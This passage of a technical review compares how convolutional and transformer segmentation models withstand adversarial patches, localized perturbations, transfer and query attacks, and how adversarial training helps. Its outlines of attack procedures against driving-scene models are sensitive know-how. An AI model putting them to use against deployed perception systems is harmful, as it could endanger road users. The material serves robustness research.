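PoolFormer has the layout of a transformer but replaces attention with pooling, and it resists the patch almost as well as the CNNs. The non-local network, which adds a global attention module to a convolutional backbone, is more vulnerable than the Swin model. The three UPerNet models share a decoder, so they come close to providing the comparison that was missing for whole-image attacks. Among them, the attacker's success rate rises from 6% with convolution to 21% with windowed attention and 79% with global attention.

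The score measures how well the attacker can make the model produce a chosen label map. A model could mislabel most of the pixels it previously got right without producing that map, so a low score doesn't show that its segmentation stayed accurate.

Yuan and colleagues also changed the attention mechanism by capping the weight that any single position can receive and randomly dropping some of the weights. This lowered the match with the false map by up to about 20% on models with global attention and about 10% on models with local attention. The result supports the idea that attention weights contribute to the vulnerability, though the remaining match suggests they aren't the only cause.

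Differences in training could still explain part of the table. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, removed these differences for image classifiers by training ResNets with exactly the same settings as DeiT, a version of the Vision Transformer. They also paired models of similar size and accuracy. Replacing one of an image's 196 patches with an adversarial one fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of the images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. Replacing two patches fooled DeiT-small on 95.4% and ResNet-50 on 59.3%.

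When the patches contained ordinary noise, blur or weather effects instead, the order reversed. With 96 of the 196 patches corrupted, DeiT-small made errors on 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 on 18.2%. Attention maps suggest that DeiT limited the harm from corrupted patches by giving them less weight, but that adversarial patches drew its attention. Being able to change how much weight each patch gets can therefore make a model more vulnerable to attack, even though it helps with accidental damage.

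### Fourteen Cityscapes models under attack

The broadest test on street scenes covers both natural and adversarial corruptions. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026) compared 12 convolutional models with two transformers, SegFormer-B0 and SegFormer-B1. The convolutional models were ICNet, PSPNet, two versions each of DeepLabV3 and DDRNet, and three each of BiSeNet and PIDNet. DDRNet, BiSeNet and PIDNet are designed for real-time use.

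The attacker could change a square of 100 by 100 or 200 by 200 pixels at the centre of each validation image, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 or 32/255. The researchers shrank the images, apparently to 512 by 1024 pixels. At that size the squares cover 1.9% and 7.6% of the image. The score counts only pixels outside the square, because almost any model fails inside it.

A single run of PGD is a weak test in this setting. When the researchers attacked road, sky and car pixels separately through the same square, they obtained quite different effects. An attack on all classes together produced nearly the same output as the attack on road, perhaps because road covers so much of the image. They therefore repeated the attack as follows:

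1. Mark every pixel that the model labels correctly on the clean image as a target.
2. Run PGD inside the square to increase the loss on the targets.
3. Record each target that now has a wrong label, and remove it from the targets.
4. Start again with the remaining targets, using the same square.
5. After the last run, count a pixel as wrong if any run changed its label to a wrong one.

The targets stay fixed during a run, so the repeated attack corrects the weakness of summed cross-entropy described earlier only between runs.

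The gain was largest for the SegFormers and PSPNet. Relative error is the share of clean accuracy lost outside the square, or one minus the retention ratio for accuracy. For squares of 200 pixels at 16/255, SegFormer's relative error rose from about 0.6 after one run to about 0.95 after five.

The combined count includes every pixel flipped in any run, so it can exceed the damage from any single perturbation. Suppose a model labels 100 pixels correctly. The first run flips 60 of them. The second flips 20 of the other 40 but leaves 30 of the first 60 correct. The two altered images have 40 and 50 correct pixels, while the combined count has only 20. SegFormer's 0.95 therefore means that nearly every label can be flipped by some perturbation in the square, but one poster would do damage closer to the 0.6. SEA, the ensemble attack described earlier, keeps one complete altered image for each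 photo, so its scores always correspond to an attack that someone could carry out.

### SegFormer-B1, DeepLabV3 and PSPNet

Clean accuracy was 80.9% for SegFormer-B1 and 80.6% for DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone. An attack on the smaller square, with three runs of 50 steps each, cut the transformer's accuracy outside the square from 0.73 to 0.25 at 16/255 and to 0.17 at 32/255. DeepLabV3 was significantly more robust, which the 0.3-point difference in clean accuracy did not predict. The paper shows DeepLabV3's results only as bars in a chart.

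The starting value of 0.73 is lower than the clean accuracy of both SegFormer models in the paper's table (79.3% and 80.9%), and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The type of accuracy is also unclear. The formula counts correct pixels, but the table is headed "MAcc", a common abbreviation for accuracy averaged over classes. The clean values of 71% to 83% fit a class average, since good models usually label around 95% of Cityscapes pixels correctly. Neither measure is mIoU, but if the figures are class averages, mIoU on the same pixels can't be higher, so the SegFormer result of 0.25 would mean an mIoU of at most 25%.

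Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to vulnerability across the rest of the group. DDRNet23 had the highest clean accuracy, at 83.2%, and DeepLabV3 with the small MobileNet backbone had one of the lowest, at 76.7%. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues list both among the models more resistant to local attacks, which counts against a general rule that more accurate models are more sensitive.

PSPNet is the main exception among the CNNs. Its accuracy dropped substantially with the 200-pixel square, and in one example the third run affected the entire image. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute this to attention mechanisms, but PSPNet's averages don't use transformer-style attention weights. DeepLabV3 also uses a global average and resisted the attack, so global averaging alone can't explain the difference. PSPNet's smaller averaging regions may matter, because the square fills more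 of a region than of the whole image. At 512 by 1024 pixels, the centred square covers about 59% of the middle cell in the 3×3 grid but 7.6% of the image.

The position of the square should matter more for a model with a limited receptive field, because a square in the corner has fewer pixels around it to disturb than one in the centre. When Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues moved the larger square to the bottom left corner, the SegFormers' relative error stayed close to its value for a central square. The CNNs' error varied more, but for PSPNet and BiSeNet with a ResNet-101 backbone, the difference between the two positions was only about 0.06 and 0.05, so a corner square still did much of the damage of a central one. Gu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in classification, where DeiT was about equally vulnerable everywhere and ResNet-18 was most vulnerable near the centre.

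A patch in the corner gives CNNs an advantage, which affects the ADE20K results. The Cityscapes attacks used central squares, which remove that advantage, and most of the CNNs still did better than the SegFormers.

### The reverse order under natural corruption

The same 14 models ranked differently under non-adversarial corruption. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues divided each image into 256-by-256-pixel squares and corrupted each square with probability one half. They scored the corrupted and clean regions separately and averaged five runs. At the highest severity, SegFormer-B1 and DeepLabV3 with ResNet compare as follows.

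| Corruption | SegFormer-B1, corrupted squares | DeepLabV3, corrupted squares | SegFormer-B1, clean squares | DeepLabV3, clean squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 66.0% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 73.0% |
| Snow | 21.1% | 22.3% | 74.5% | 66.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 42.2% | 16.3% | 77.7% | 58.1% |

Inside the corrupted squares, SegFormer has a clear advantage only under noise, but in the clean squares it is ahead under all three corruptions. Noise elsewhere in the image lowered SegFormer's score in the clean squares by about three points and DeepLabV3's by more than 22. So a CNN's errors can also spread far beyond the damaged area, despite its smaller effective receptive field.

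Clean accuracy also predicts these results poorly. For the strongest noise, its rank correlation across all 14 models is about 0.55 with accuracy in the clean squares and about zero with accuracy in the noisy squares. DDRNet23, the most accurate model on clean images, scored 13.7% in the noisy squares, while SegFormer-B0 scored 34.8%.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues suggest that attention lets SegFormer use the undamaged parts of the image, which agrees with the attention maps for DeiT. However, their two transformers belong to one family, so the results support a contrast between SegFormer and these particular CNNs more firmly than a general one between transformers and CNNs.

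Since the two families have different weaknesses, the researchers also combined pairs of models by averaging their class probabilities:

g = γ · f₁ + (1 − γ) · f₂

Here f₁ is a CNN and f₂ is a SegFormer. At γ = 0.4, the combination kept most of the CNN's resistance to local attacks and made considerably fewer errors under noise, with no loss of clean accuracy. The attacks targeted the combined model directly, so the result doesn't depend on the attacker ignoring one of the two models. The exact mixture is uncertain because, according to the paper, a larger γ makes the combination more robust to noise and less robust to attacks, which is the opposite of what the formula implies when f₁ is the CNN.

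### Patches for real-time models

The attacks on the 14 models used a new, faint perturbation for each image. A printed patch has to work on scenes that the attacker hasn't seen, but it doesn't have to be faint. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) trained one 200 by 200 patch for each of seven models, using Cityscapes training images that were randomly rescaled, cropped and flipped. The patches were then pasted onto the centre of the full-size validation images, with a patch of random noise as the baseline.

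| Model | mIoU with random patch | mIoU with the model's own patch | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.0% | 79.1% | 88% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.5% | 77.9% | 90% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2% | 73.2% | 85% |
| SegFormer | 81.2% | 44.9% | 55% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1% | 65.1% | 91% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4% | 29.9% | 44% |
| ICNet | 65.6% | 62.0% | 95% |

SegFormer lost more accuracy than five of the six CNNs did, which agrees with the results for faint perturbations. In the example images, the CNN patches caused errors mostly near the patch, while SegFormer's patch made it mislabel distant sky and vegetation as building. But BiSeNetV2, a CNN, lost even more accuracy than SegFormer, so backbone type alone doesn't determine how much a model loses. The 14-model study doesn't contradict the BiSeNetV2 result, because its three BiSeNets appear to be versions of the original BiSeNet.

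SegFormer may look weaker than it is because its patch received about 45,000 training updates and each CNN patch about 15,000. The counts differ because SegFormer's memory use limited training to one image at a time. The PIDNets' clean scores also look too high. Xie and colleagues measured 84.0% for the largest SegFormer on the same validation set, so 90% for a lightweight CNN suggests that the PIDNets may have been trained on validation images. Their place at the top of the clean ranking is therefore doubtful.

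The patches hardly worked on models other than the one they were trained for. Compared with random noise, they lowered the mIoU of any other model by less than a quarter of a point, even within the PIDNet family.

In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a single patch to work on several models. They optimised it first on SegFormer alone and then on SegFormer and PIDNet-S together, with a term that rewards changes that harm both. Another term drew SegFormer's attention to the patch. They placed the patch near poles, the class for which SegFormer's predictions were least certain. They did not use the other four models in training.

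| Model | Clean mIoU | mIoU with OmniPatch | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.4% | 75.3% | 83% |
| PIDNet-S | 87.0% | 73.0% | 84% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.8% | 73.9% | 85% |
| SegFormer | 74.3% | 67.8% | 91% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.5% | 64.1% | 90% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1% | 60.4% | 87% |

SegFormer lost the least, although the attackers had full access to it. This conflicts with the earlier results, but it is weak evidence that SegFormer resists patches. A patch made only for SegFormer can lower its score much further (the 45% in the previous table). OmniPatch has to work on two very different models at once, and Aggarwal and colleagues also had to shrink SegFormer's input to save memory. In image classification, *Patch-Fool* (2022) found that the robustness ranking of transformers and CNNs depends on the density and strength of the perturbation, so a change of ranking between attacks isn't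 surprising.

Much of OmniPatch's effect depends on its location. With the patch at the centre of the image, PIDNet-L scored 85.5% and SegFormer scored 73.1%, a loss of only about one point for SegFormer. The random-patch scores in the paper nearly match those Shekhar and colleagues measured for a centred patch, so the random patch was probably at the centre too. If so, the comparison between OmniPatch and random noise mixes the effects of the pattern and of covering a more sensitive part of the scene.

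The six models rank almost the same by clean mIoU as by mIoU under OmniPatch, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Clean mIoU correlates negatively (−0.77) with the share of mIoU each model keeps. The PIDNets remain the most accurate under attack but lose the largest shares, possibly because the patch was trained on one of them. When a separate patch is made for each model, baseline and attacked mIoU have a correlation of 0.82, but SegFormer falls from fourth place to sixth, behind ICNet, which had the lowest baseline mIoU.

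## Attacks made without access to the model

A patch made for one segmentation model hardly affects another, but faint perturbations of the whole image transfer much better. On Cityscapes, SegFormer and SETR usually withstand transfer and query attacks better than CNNs with similar clean mIoU. However, part of their advantage under transfer attacks comes from the choice of surrogate, the model the attacker uses to compute the perturbation.

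### Why a perturbation transfers

A single attack step shows what a transfer score measures. Let g be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the colour values, and h the gradient of the target's loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every colour value by ε in the direction of the sign of g. For small ε, the target's loss then rises by about

ε · Σᵢ sign(gᵢ) · hᵢ = ε · ‖h‖₁ · (2a − 1)

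Here ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of h, which measures how sensitive the target is. The agreement a is the share of that sum that comes from colour values where the two gradients have the same sign. The attack works as well as a white-box attack when a = 1, and its gains and losses cancel when a = 0.5.

Suppose target A has a sensitivity of 1 and an agreement of 0.8 with the surrogate, while target B has a sensitivity of 2 and an agreement of 0.6. The transferred attack raises the loss by 0.6ε for A and by 0.4ε for B. B looks more robust, although a white-box attack would raise its loss twice as much as A's. A transfer score therefore reflects a model's similarity to the surrogate as well as its robustness.

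Models that compute similar features tend to respond to the same changes in an image, so their gradients agree more often. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls it "feature fixation" when a perturbation overfits the features its surrogate model relies on. The paper's heat maps show that an FCN, a PSPNet and two DeepLab versions rely on different parts of the same photograph.

How well an attack transfers also depends on which of the surrogate's layers it disturbs. *FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) attacks the surrogate's internal features instead of its output labels. Its perturbations reduce the similarity between clean and attacked features at each position, and between positions that looked alike in the clean image, such as those on two cars. Attacks on the middle layers of the backbone transferred best. Park and colleagues suggest that early layers capture only simple textures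 and that late layers are too specific to one model.

### Nine models and an FCN surrogate

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* reports enough Cityscapes results to calculate a rank correlation. The table below covers PGD perturbations computed on an FCN and includes every target model except the FCN itself, for which the attack is white-box. Rank 1 is again the lowest score.

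| Model | Clean mIoU | mIoU under attack | Clean rank | Attacked rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 76.54% | 33.96% | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| UPerNet | 77.10% | 3.74% | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| PSANet | 77.63% | 3.43% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 77.85% | 3.61% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| SETR | 78.10% | 42.09% | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 78.34% | 6.83% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ISANet | 78.49% | 3.31% | 7 | 1 | 36 |
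| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 79.09% | 3.52% | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 80.20% | 8.09% | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 140, so

ρ = 1 − 6 · 140 / (9 · 80) = −0.17

For the seven CNNs alone, new ranks give a sum of 46 and a correlation of 0.18.

Neither correlation differs reliably from zero. The approximate 95% confidence intervals run from −0.76 to 0.57 for the nine independent models, where the correlation is −0.17, and from −0.68 to 0.83 for the seven CNNs. The clean scores also span less than four points, which limits how much clean mIoU can predict.

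The CNN correlation depends heavily on the two models with ResNet-101. Among the other five CNNs, which score between 3.3% and 3.7%, the correlation is −0.5. Differences that small provide almost no information about robustness, since all seven CNNs do worse than the fixed label map.

The gap between the CNNs and the two transformers is far too large to be a floor effect. SegFormer has the lowest clean mIoU of the nine models, yet it keeps more than four times as much mIoU under attack as the best CNN. Clean mIoU does not predict this gap, though the convolutional surrogate may account for part of it.

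### SegFormer as the surrogate

The same paper repeats the attack with two other surrogates. The scores below are mIoU under PGD, and "own" marks a white-box attack.

| Target | FCN surrogate | DeepLabV3 (ResNet-50) surrogate | SegFormer surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2.0% (own) | 7.6% | 31.4% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 6.8% | 11.4% | 33.6% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 8.1% | 15.0% | 35.2% |
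| SegFormer | 34.0% | 41.0% | 1.9% (own) |
| SETR | 42.1% | 48.4% | 43.2% |

When SegFormer is the surrogate, all eight CNNs keep between 27% and 35%, about as much as SegFormer keeps when the FCN is the surrogate. Much of SegFormer's apparent advantage over the CNNs therefore comes from its differences from the FCN. A white-box attack reduces SegFormer to 1.9%, so it has no general resistance to faint perturbations.

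Unlike the other models, SETR keeps 42% to 48% whichever surrogate the attacker uses, and perturbations from another transformer hurt it no more than those from the FCN. SETR may resist transferred perturbations better than the others, or its features may be unlike those of all three surrogates. Transformers don't necessarily compute similar features, and SETR's plain Vision Transformer, unlike SegFormer, keeps a single resolution throughout.

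The rank correlation between clean and attacked mIoU is 0.07 with the SegFormer surrogate, again over nine models. It is now positive instead of negative, but still too weak for clean mIoU to predict attacked mIoU.

An attack that is stronger against its own surrogate can transfer worse. On DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50, CosPGD reduced mIoU to 0.64% and PGD reduced it to 0.81%. When transferred to the ResNet-101 version, CosPGD reduced mIoU to only 20.3%, while PGD reduced it to 15.0%. A variant with momentum, which combines the current gradient with those of earlier steps, reduced it to 9.6%. The strongest white-box attacks are therefore a poor choice for testing transfer.

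The paper's own attack, BMAT, adjusts the surrogate's weights while it builds the perturbation and learns where to start the search. With SegFormer as the surrogate, it reduced the CNNs to between 9% and 14%, but SETR only to 38%. BMAT chose the starting point using a second model, GCNet, which is a CNN and so could have steered the perturbation towards the CNN targets. A competing method that also used GCNet did no better than PGD, so access to a second model can't explain the whole gain.

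### The surrogate's backbone can reverse the ranking

Downloaded models often differ in training as well as architecture. Liang and Pun (2026) reduced the training differences in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* by training nine Cityscapes models with the same settings. They attacked the 500 validation images at 768 by 768 pixels, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 10/255. The last column of the table shows a stronger transfer attack, aligned SIA, explained in the next part of this section.

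| Model and backbone | Clean mIoU | SegPGD from DeepLabV3 | SegPGD from SegFormer | Aligned SIA from DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 68.4% | 0.8% (own) | 42.0% | 1.8% (own) |
| FPN, ResNet-50 | 66.1% | 6.9% | 38.8% | 2.6% |
| DeepLabV3, EfficientNet | 62.8% | 43.4% | 41.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 69.4% | 34.3% | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| PSPNet, DenseNet | 59.5% | 17.4% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
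| U-Net++, Xception | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.5% | 5.2% |
| UPerNet, VGG | 66.5% | 33.9% | 23.8% | 3.7% |
| DPT, Vision Transformer | 63.0% | 53.8% | 48.2% | 23.3% |
| SegFormer-B2 | 71.9% | 51.5% | 0.6% (own) | 8.3% |

The backbone matters more than the decoder here. Against SegPGD perturbations generated on DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone, an FPN with the same backbone keeps 7%, while a DeepLabV3 with an EfficientNet backbone keeps 43%. Both target models are CNNs, so the gap between two CNNs can be as large as the one usually attributed to transformers.

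Using two dissimilar surrogates helps separate a target's fragility from its similarity to the surrogate. The FPN does badly only when the surrogate shares its backbone. PSPNet with DenseNet does badly under both surrogates, which suggests that it is fragile. DPT does well under both. Across the eight targets, the rank correlation between clean and attacked mIoU is about 0.3 with either surrogate, which is too weak to be useful even if it is not due to chance.

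SegTrans shows more clearly how the choice of surrogate can affect a correlation. Song and colleagues combined four CNN designs with three backbones and attacked each of the 12 resulting models using each of the others as the surrogate. Subtracting the mIoU losses they report from the clean scores gives the following ranges of mIoU under attack on Cityscapes, excluding each surrogate's own score.

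| Target's backbone | Clean mIoU | Attack from FCN with MobileNet | Attack from FCN with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 56–62% | 0.4–1.5% | 12–18% |
| ResNet-50 | 57–63% | 7–11% | 0.6–2.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 59–64% | 9–16% | 3.5–8.7% |

The rank correlation between clean and attacked mIoU across the 11 targets is 0.71 with the MobileNet surrogate and −0.34 with the ResNet-50 surrogate. Whether more accurate CNNs appear more or less robust therefore depends on which surrogate an evaluator uses. The positive correlation arises largely because the MobileNet targets, which resemble the first surrogate, mostly have low clean scores.

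Song and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate has little effect on how well their attack works. That is reasonable from an attacker's point of view, since attacks built on every surrogate did heavy damage, but the choice of surrogate determines how the target models rank by vulnerability.

### Stronger transfer attacks and the transformer advantage

Attackers commonly make a perturbation less specific to its surrogate by computing the gradient on several randomly altered copies of the image and averaging the results. They may resize or rotate the copies, or cut them into blocks and shuffle the blocks. Such attacks work well in classification, where an image keeps its label when its parts move. In segmentation, moving a car without moving its pixel labels makes the attack compute the wrong gradient.

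Liang and Pun correct this by rearranging the label map in the same way as the image. With T for the whole alteration, S for the part of it that moves pixels, and N altered copies, the averaged gradient is

ḡ = (1/N) Σ ∇ₓ L( f(T(x)), S(y) )

For an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks, the correction lowered average mIoU across the nine models from 40.0% to 10.1%. A researcher who applied the classification version unchanged would have greatly overestimated how well the models resist transferred attacks.

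SIA, which applies various changes to different blocks of the image, removes most of SegFormer's lead once the labels are aligned. With DeepLabV3 as the surrogate, SegFormer falls to 8.3%, level with DeepLabV3 on EfficientNet at 8.2%, while DPT keeps 23.3%. Across the four aligned attacks and both surrogates, DPT keeps between 19% and 32%. DPT and SETR both use a plain Vision Transformer as the backbone, so the more durable advantage is specific to plain Vision Transformer backbones rather than common to all transformers. However, this distinction rests on only two models, and neither study used a plain Vision Transformer as the surrogate.

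Park and colleagues found a larger and more persistent advantage for transformers. They transferred attacks between CNNs and transformers in both directions on Cityscapes, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. With PSPNet on ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PGD left the ResNet-101 versions of PSPNet and DeepLabV3 with about 19% each, while SegFormer-B0 kept 48.9% and Mask2Former 59.7%. SegFormer-B0 had the lowest clean mIoU of the four targets, at 60.6%, and the others had 66% to 68%.

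The advantage was smaller when Mask2Former was the surrogate. SegFormer-B0 kept 81% of its clean mIoU, while the two ResNet-101 models kept 64% and 72%. Park and colleagues' own attack was much stronger, but the transformers still did better than the CNNs. With PSPNet as the surrogate, the attack left the two CNNs with 3% to 5%, SegFormer-B0 with 41.3% and Mask2Former with 47.3%.

These results conflict with the near-tie that Liang and Pun found for SegFormer under aligned SIA. The two studies used different SegFormer sizes, budgets and training, and neither tested the other's attack. In both studies, a better method more than halved some of the scores without more access to the target.

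### SegPAR, an attack that sees only labels

Query attacks need no surrogate, so likeness to one can't distort the comparison. They don't need gradients either, so uninformative gradients can't make a model look robust. The attack in *SegPAR* may change its few pixels completely. It works as follows:

1. The attacker submits the clean image and uses the predicted label map to divide it into one region per class.
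2. A small network, trained during the attack by trial and error, picks pixels within each region and sets their red, green and blue values to 0 or 255.
3. The attacker submits the altered image and compares the new labels with the original prediction.
4. For each region, the network receives a reward based on how many more pixels now differ from the original prediction.
5. When the reward stops improving, the attacker keeps the best altered image and resumes the search from there.

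The reward in step 4 avoids a flaw in a simpler version, which counted every label change between queries and so also rewarded the network when a wrong label became right again.

The evaluation used 100 validation images per dataset and allowed up to 1,000 queries per image. Against undefended models, the attack altered 2% to 4% of image pixels. These percentages are small, but 3.3% of a full Cityscapes frame is about 70,000 pixels.

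| Model | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked | ADE20K, clean | ADE20K, attacked | PASCAL VOC, clean | PASCAL VOC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 79.8% | 10.1% | 37.7% | 8.0% | 86.1% | 23.8% |
| PSPNet | 79.3% | 5.7% | 38.0% | 8.7% | 86.0% | 24.0% |
| SegFormer | 80.2% | 34.1% | 41.2% | 20.9% | not tested | not tested |
| SETR | 78.0% | 48.1% | 39.7% | 24.9% | not tested | not tested |

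The robustness ranking on Cityscapes matches the one from the FCN transfer attacks, with SETR ahead of SegFormer and both far ahead of the CNNs. Three older query attacks, tested under the same limit, also did more damage to both CNNs than to either transformer, on Cityscapes and on ADE20K. The transformers' advantage against attackers without model access therefore does not come only from the use of convolutional surrogates.

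*SegPAR* doesn't discuss clean mIoU as an indicator of robustness, but its results show that it would be unreliable. On Cityscapes, the four models' clean scores lie within 2.2 points of each other, while their attacked scores range from 5.7% to 48.1%. SETR has the lowest clean score and the highest attacked score. The rank correlation between clean and attacked scores is −0.2 on Cityscapes and 0.8 on ADE20K, where the transformers happen to be more accurate on clean images. With only four models, the type of backbone accounts for both correlations. On PASCAL VOC, the two CNNs score almost the same as each other both before and after the attack, so there is no ranking to predict.

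*SegPAR* offers the explanation that transformers resist local changes better because they capture global context. This fits poorly with the localized attacks, in which a small square chosen using gradients made SegFormer mislabel most of the scene. The kind of disturbance may matter more, since scattered pixels at full brightness or darkness resemble noise, which SegFormer also withstood better than the CNNs did.

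The transformers' scores may also be further from the worst case. Under the same limit of 1,000 queries, the best older attack left SegFormer with 56.6% on Cityscapes, and SegPAR lowered this to 34.1%. A better search or more queries might lower it again.

### Defended CNNs and image resolution

The attack was also run on CNNs trained with standard adversarial training (SAT) or with DDC-AT, a variant for segmentation.

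| Model | Training | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked | PASCAL VOC, clean | PASCAL VOC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | Ordinary | 79.8% | 10.1% | 86.1% | 23.8% |
| DeepLabV3 | SAT | 69.3% | 39.4% | 77.5% | 32.6% |
| DeepLabV3 | DDC-AT | 71.0% | 42.8% | 82.8% | 29.7% |
| PSPNet | Ordinary | 79.3% | 5.7% | 86.0% | 24.0% |
| PSPNet | SAT | 67.7% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 33.2% |
| PSPNet | DDC-AT | 71.4% | 40.5% | 83.5% | 38.2% |

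On Cityscapes, the defended CNNs do better under attack than the undefended SegFormer, although their clean mIoU is 9 to 12 points lower. Training can therefore affect robustness more than the choice between a CNN and a transformer does, at least for this attack. Among these six CNNs, the two with the highest clean mIoU are also the two most vulnerable.

On PASCAL VOC, the defences add only 6 to 14 points. *SegPAR* conjectures that image resolution is part of the reason. A larger image has many more pixel combinations, so a search with 1,000 queries is less likely to find a harmful one, and adversarial training makes harmful combinations even rarer. A side result supports this explanation. Adding the new reward to an older attack that searches the whole image at once made that attack stronger on ADE20K and PASCAL VOC but weaker on Cityscapes, where useful rewards were presumably too rare.

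Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because the undefended CNNs lost more accuracy on the large Cityscapes images than on the small PASCAL VOC ones. The datasets also differ in their scenes and classes, so attacking the same Cityscapes models at several image sizes would be a more direct test of resolution's effect. The PASCAL VOC figures also call for some caution, because the PSPNet with standard adversarial training has a higher clean mIoU than the ordinary PSPNet. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so the two models may differ in other ways.

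Transferred perturbations can harm defended CNNs even less. Park and colleagues tested a PSPNet with ResNet-50 and standard adversarial training. PGD perturbations generated on a PSPNet with ResNet-101 lowered its score from 73.5% to 69.3%, while their own attack on internal features lowered it to 60.4%.

### Promptable segmentation models

Newer segmentation models don't have a fixed list of classes. SAM3, for example, segments every object that matches a short text prompt, and users can also mark an object with a point or a box. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) tested SAM3 and two related models with universal perturbations, each a fixed pattern that works on many images, at a budget of 10/255.

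The attack mainly targets the part of the model that predicts whether the requested object is present. It lowers the model's confidence in the object's presence for text, point and box prompts together, and concentrates on the prompts that are hardest to defeat. On images from the SA-CO dataset with text prompts, the average mIoU of the three models fell from 78.4% to 4.0%.

| Model | Clean mIoU | mIoU under attack |
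|---|---|---|
| SAM3 | 87.5% | 0.1% |
| EfficientSAM3 | 75.1% | 11.2% |
| SAM3.1 | 72.7% | 0.6% |

Here mIoU measures the overlap between the predicted and true masks of the requested objects, so these figures aren't comparable with Cityscapes scores. SAM3 was the most accurate of the three on clean images and the least accurate under attack, but three related models can't establish a trend.

Zhou and colleagues computed the perturbations with full access to an openly available model, so the main results don't show what an attacker without that access could do. However, the attacker needs no access to the images or prompts a user will submit. A pattern computed on SA-CO reduced SAM3's score to below 1% on images from three other datasets with point prompts. Perturbations made for one of the models also lowered the others' scores. For a product built on an open model, the distinction between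 white-box and transfer attacks may matter little, because anyone can download that model and compute perturbations on it.

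## Adversarial training and the loss of clean accuracy

On Cityscapes, adversarially trained CNNs withstood the query attack in *SegPAR* better than an undefended SegFormer, despite their lower clean mIoU. Most published defences for segmentation models have failed against the harder attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model, and the defended models' clean mIoU was a poor predictor of these failures. Two models can each lose about two points of clean mIoU in adversarial training, yet one may keep almost half of its accuracy under attack while the other keeps none.

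### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest loss after an attack:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here E is the average over the training images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is the training itself. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training alternates between the two:

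1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run a few steps of PGD against the model as it currently stands.
3. Update the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images.
4. Discard the perturbations and start again, because the updated model has different weaknesses.

Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with k steps takes k + 1 times as much computation as usual, as Croce and colleagues note. Two steps can be enough for image classifiers. Segmentation attacks need more, and *SegPGD* cites earlier work that used over 100. Training with that many would take about 100 times as long as usual, so researchers use between two and seven. The model then trains on weak perturbations and may learn to resist only those.

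Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that an attacker can flip within the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy minus this error, so it can lie anywhere between zero and clean accuracy. Adversarial training reduces the boundary error but usually raises the clean error.

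### Half-clean batches

*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) was the first broad study of adversarial training for segmentation. Xu et al. found that this training slowed learning on clean images, so they attacked only half of the images in each batch.

Their main method, DDC-AT, also adds two temporary branches to the network. An auxiliary branch trains on the clean pixels whose predicted labels change under attack. The main branch trains on the remaining clean pixels and all the attacked ones, and a mask branch learns to predict this division. Clean pixels move to the main branch as their predictions become stable under attack. Only the main branch remains after training, so the defence adds no computation at inference.

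SegPGD-AT keeps the half-clean batches but computes the perturbations with SegPGD instead of PGD. *SegPGD* gives these Cityscapes results for PSPNet at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean mIoU | After 10 steps of PGD | After 100 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| DDC-AT | 71.9% | 24.4% | 13.0% |
| SegPGD-AT, 3 steps | 71.0% | 33.5% | 13.0% |
| SegPGD-AT, 7 steps | 70.2% | 27.1% | 23.1% |

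These defences seemed to offer real protection while lowering clean mIoU by two to four points. The seven-step model lost only four points between 10 and 100 attack steps. Such a small drop shows only that one particular attack has stopped improving, so the model's worst-case score could still be much lower.

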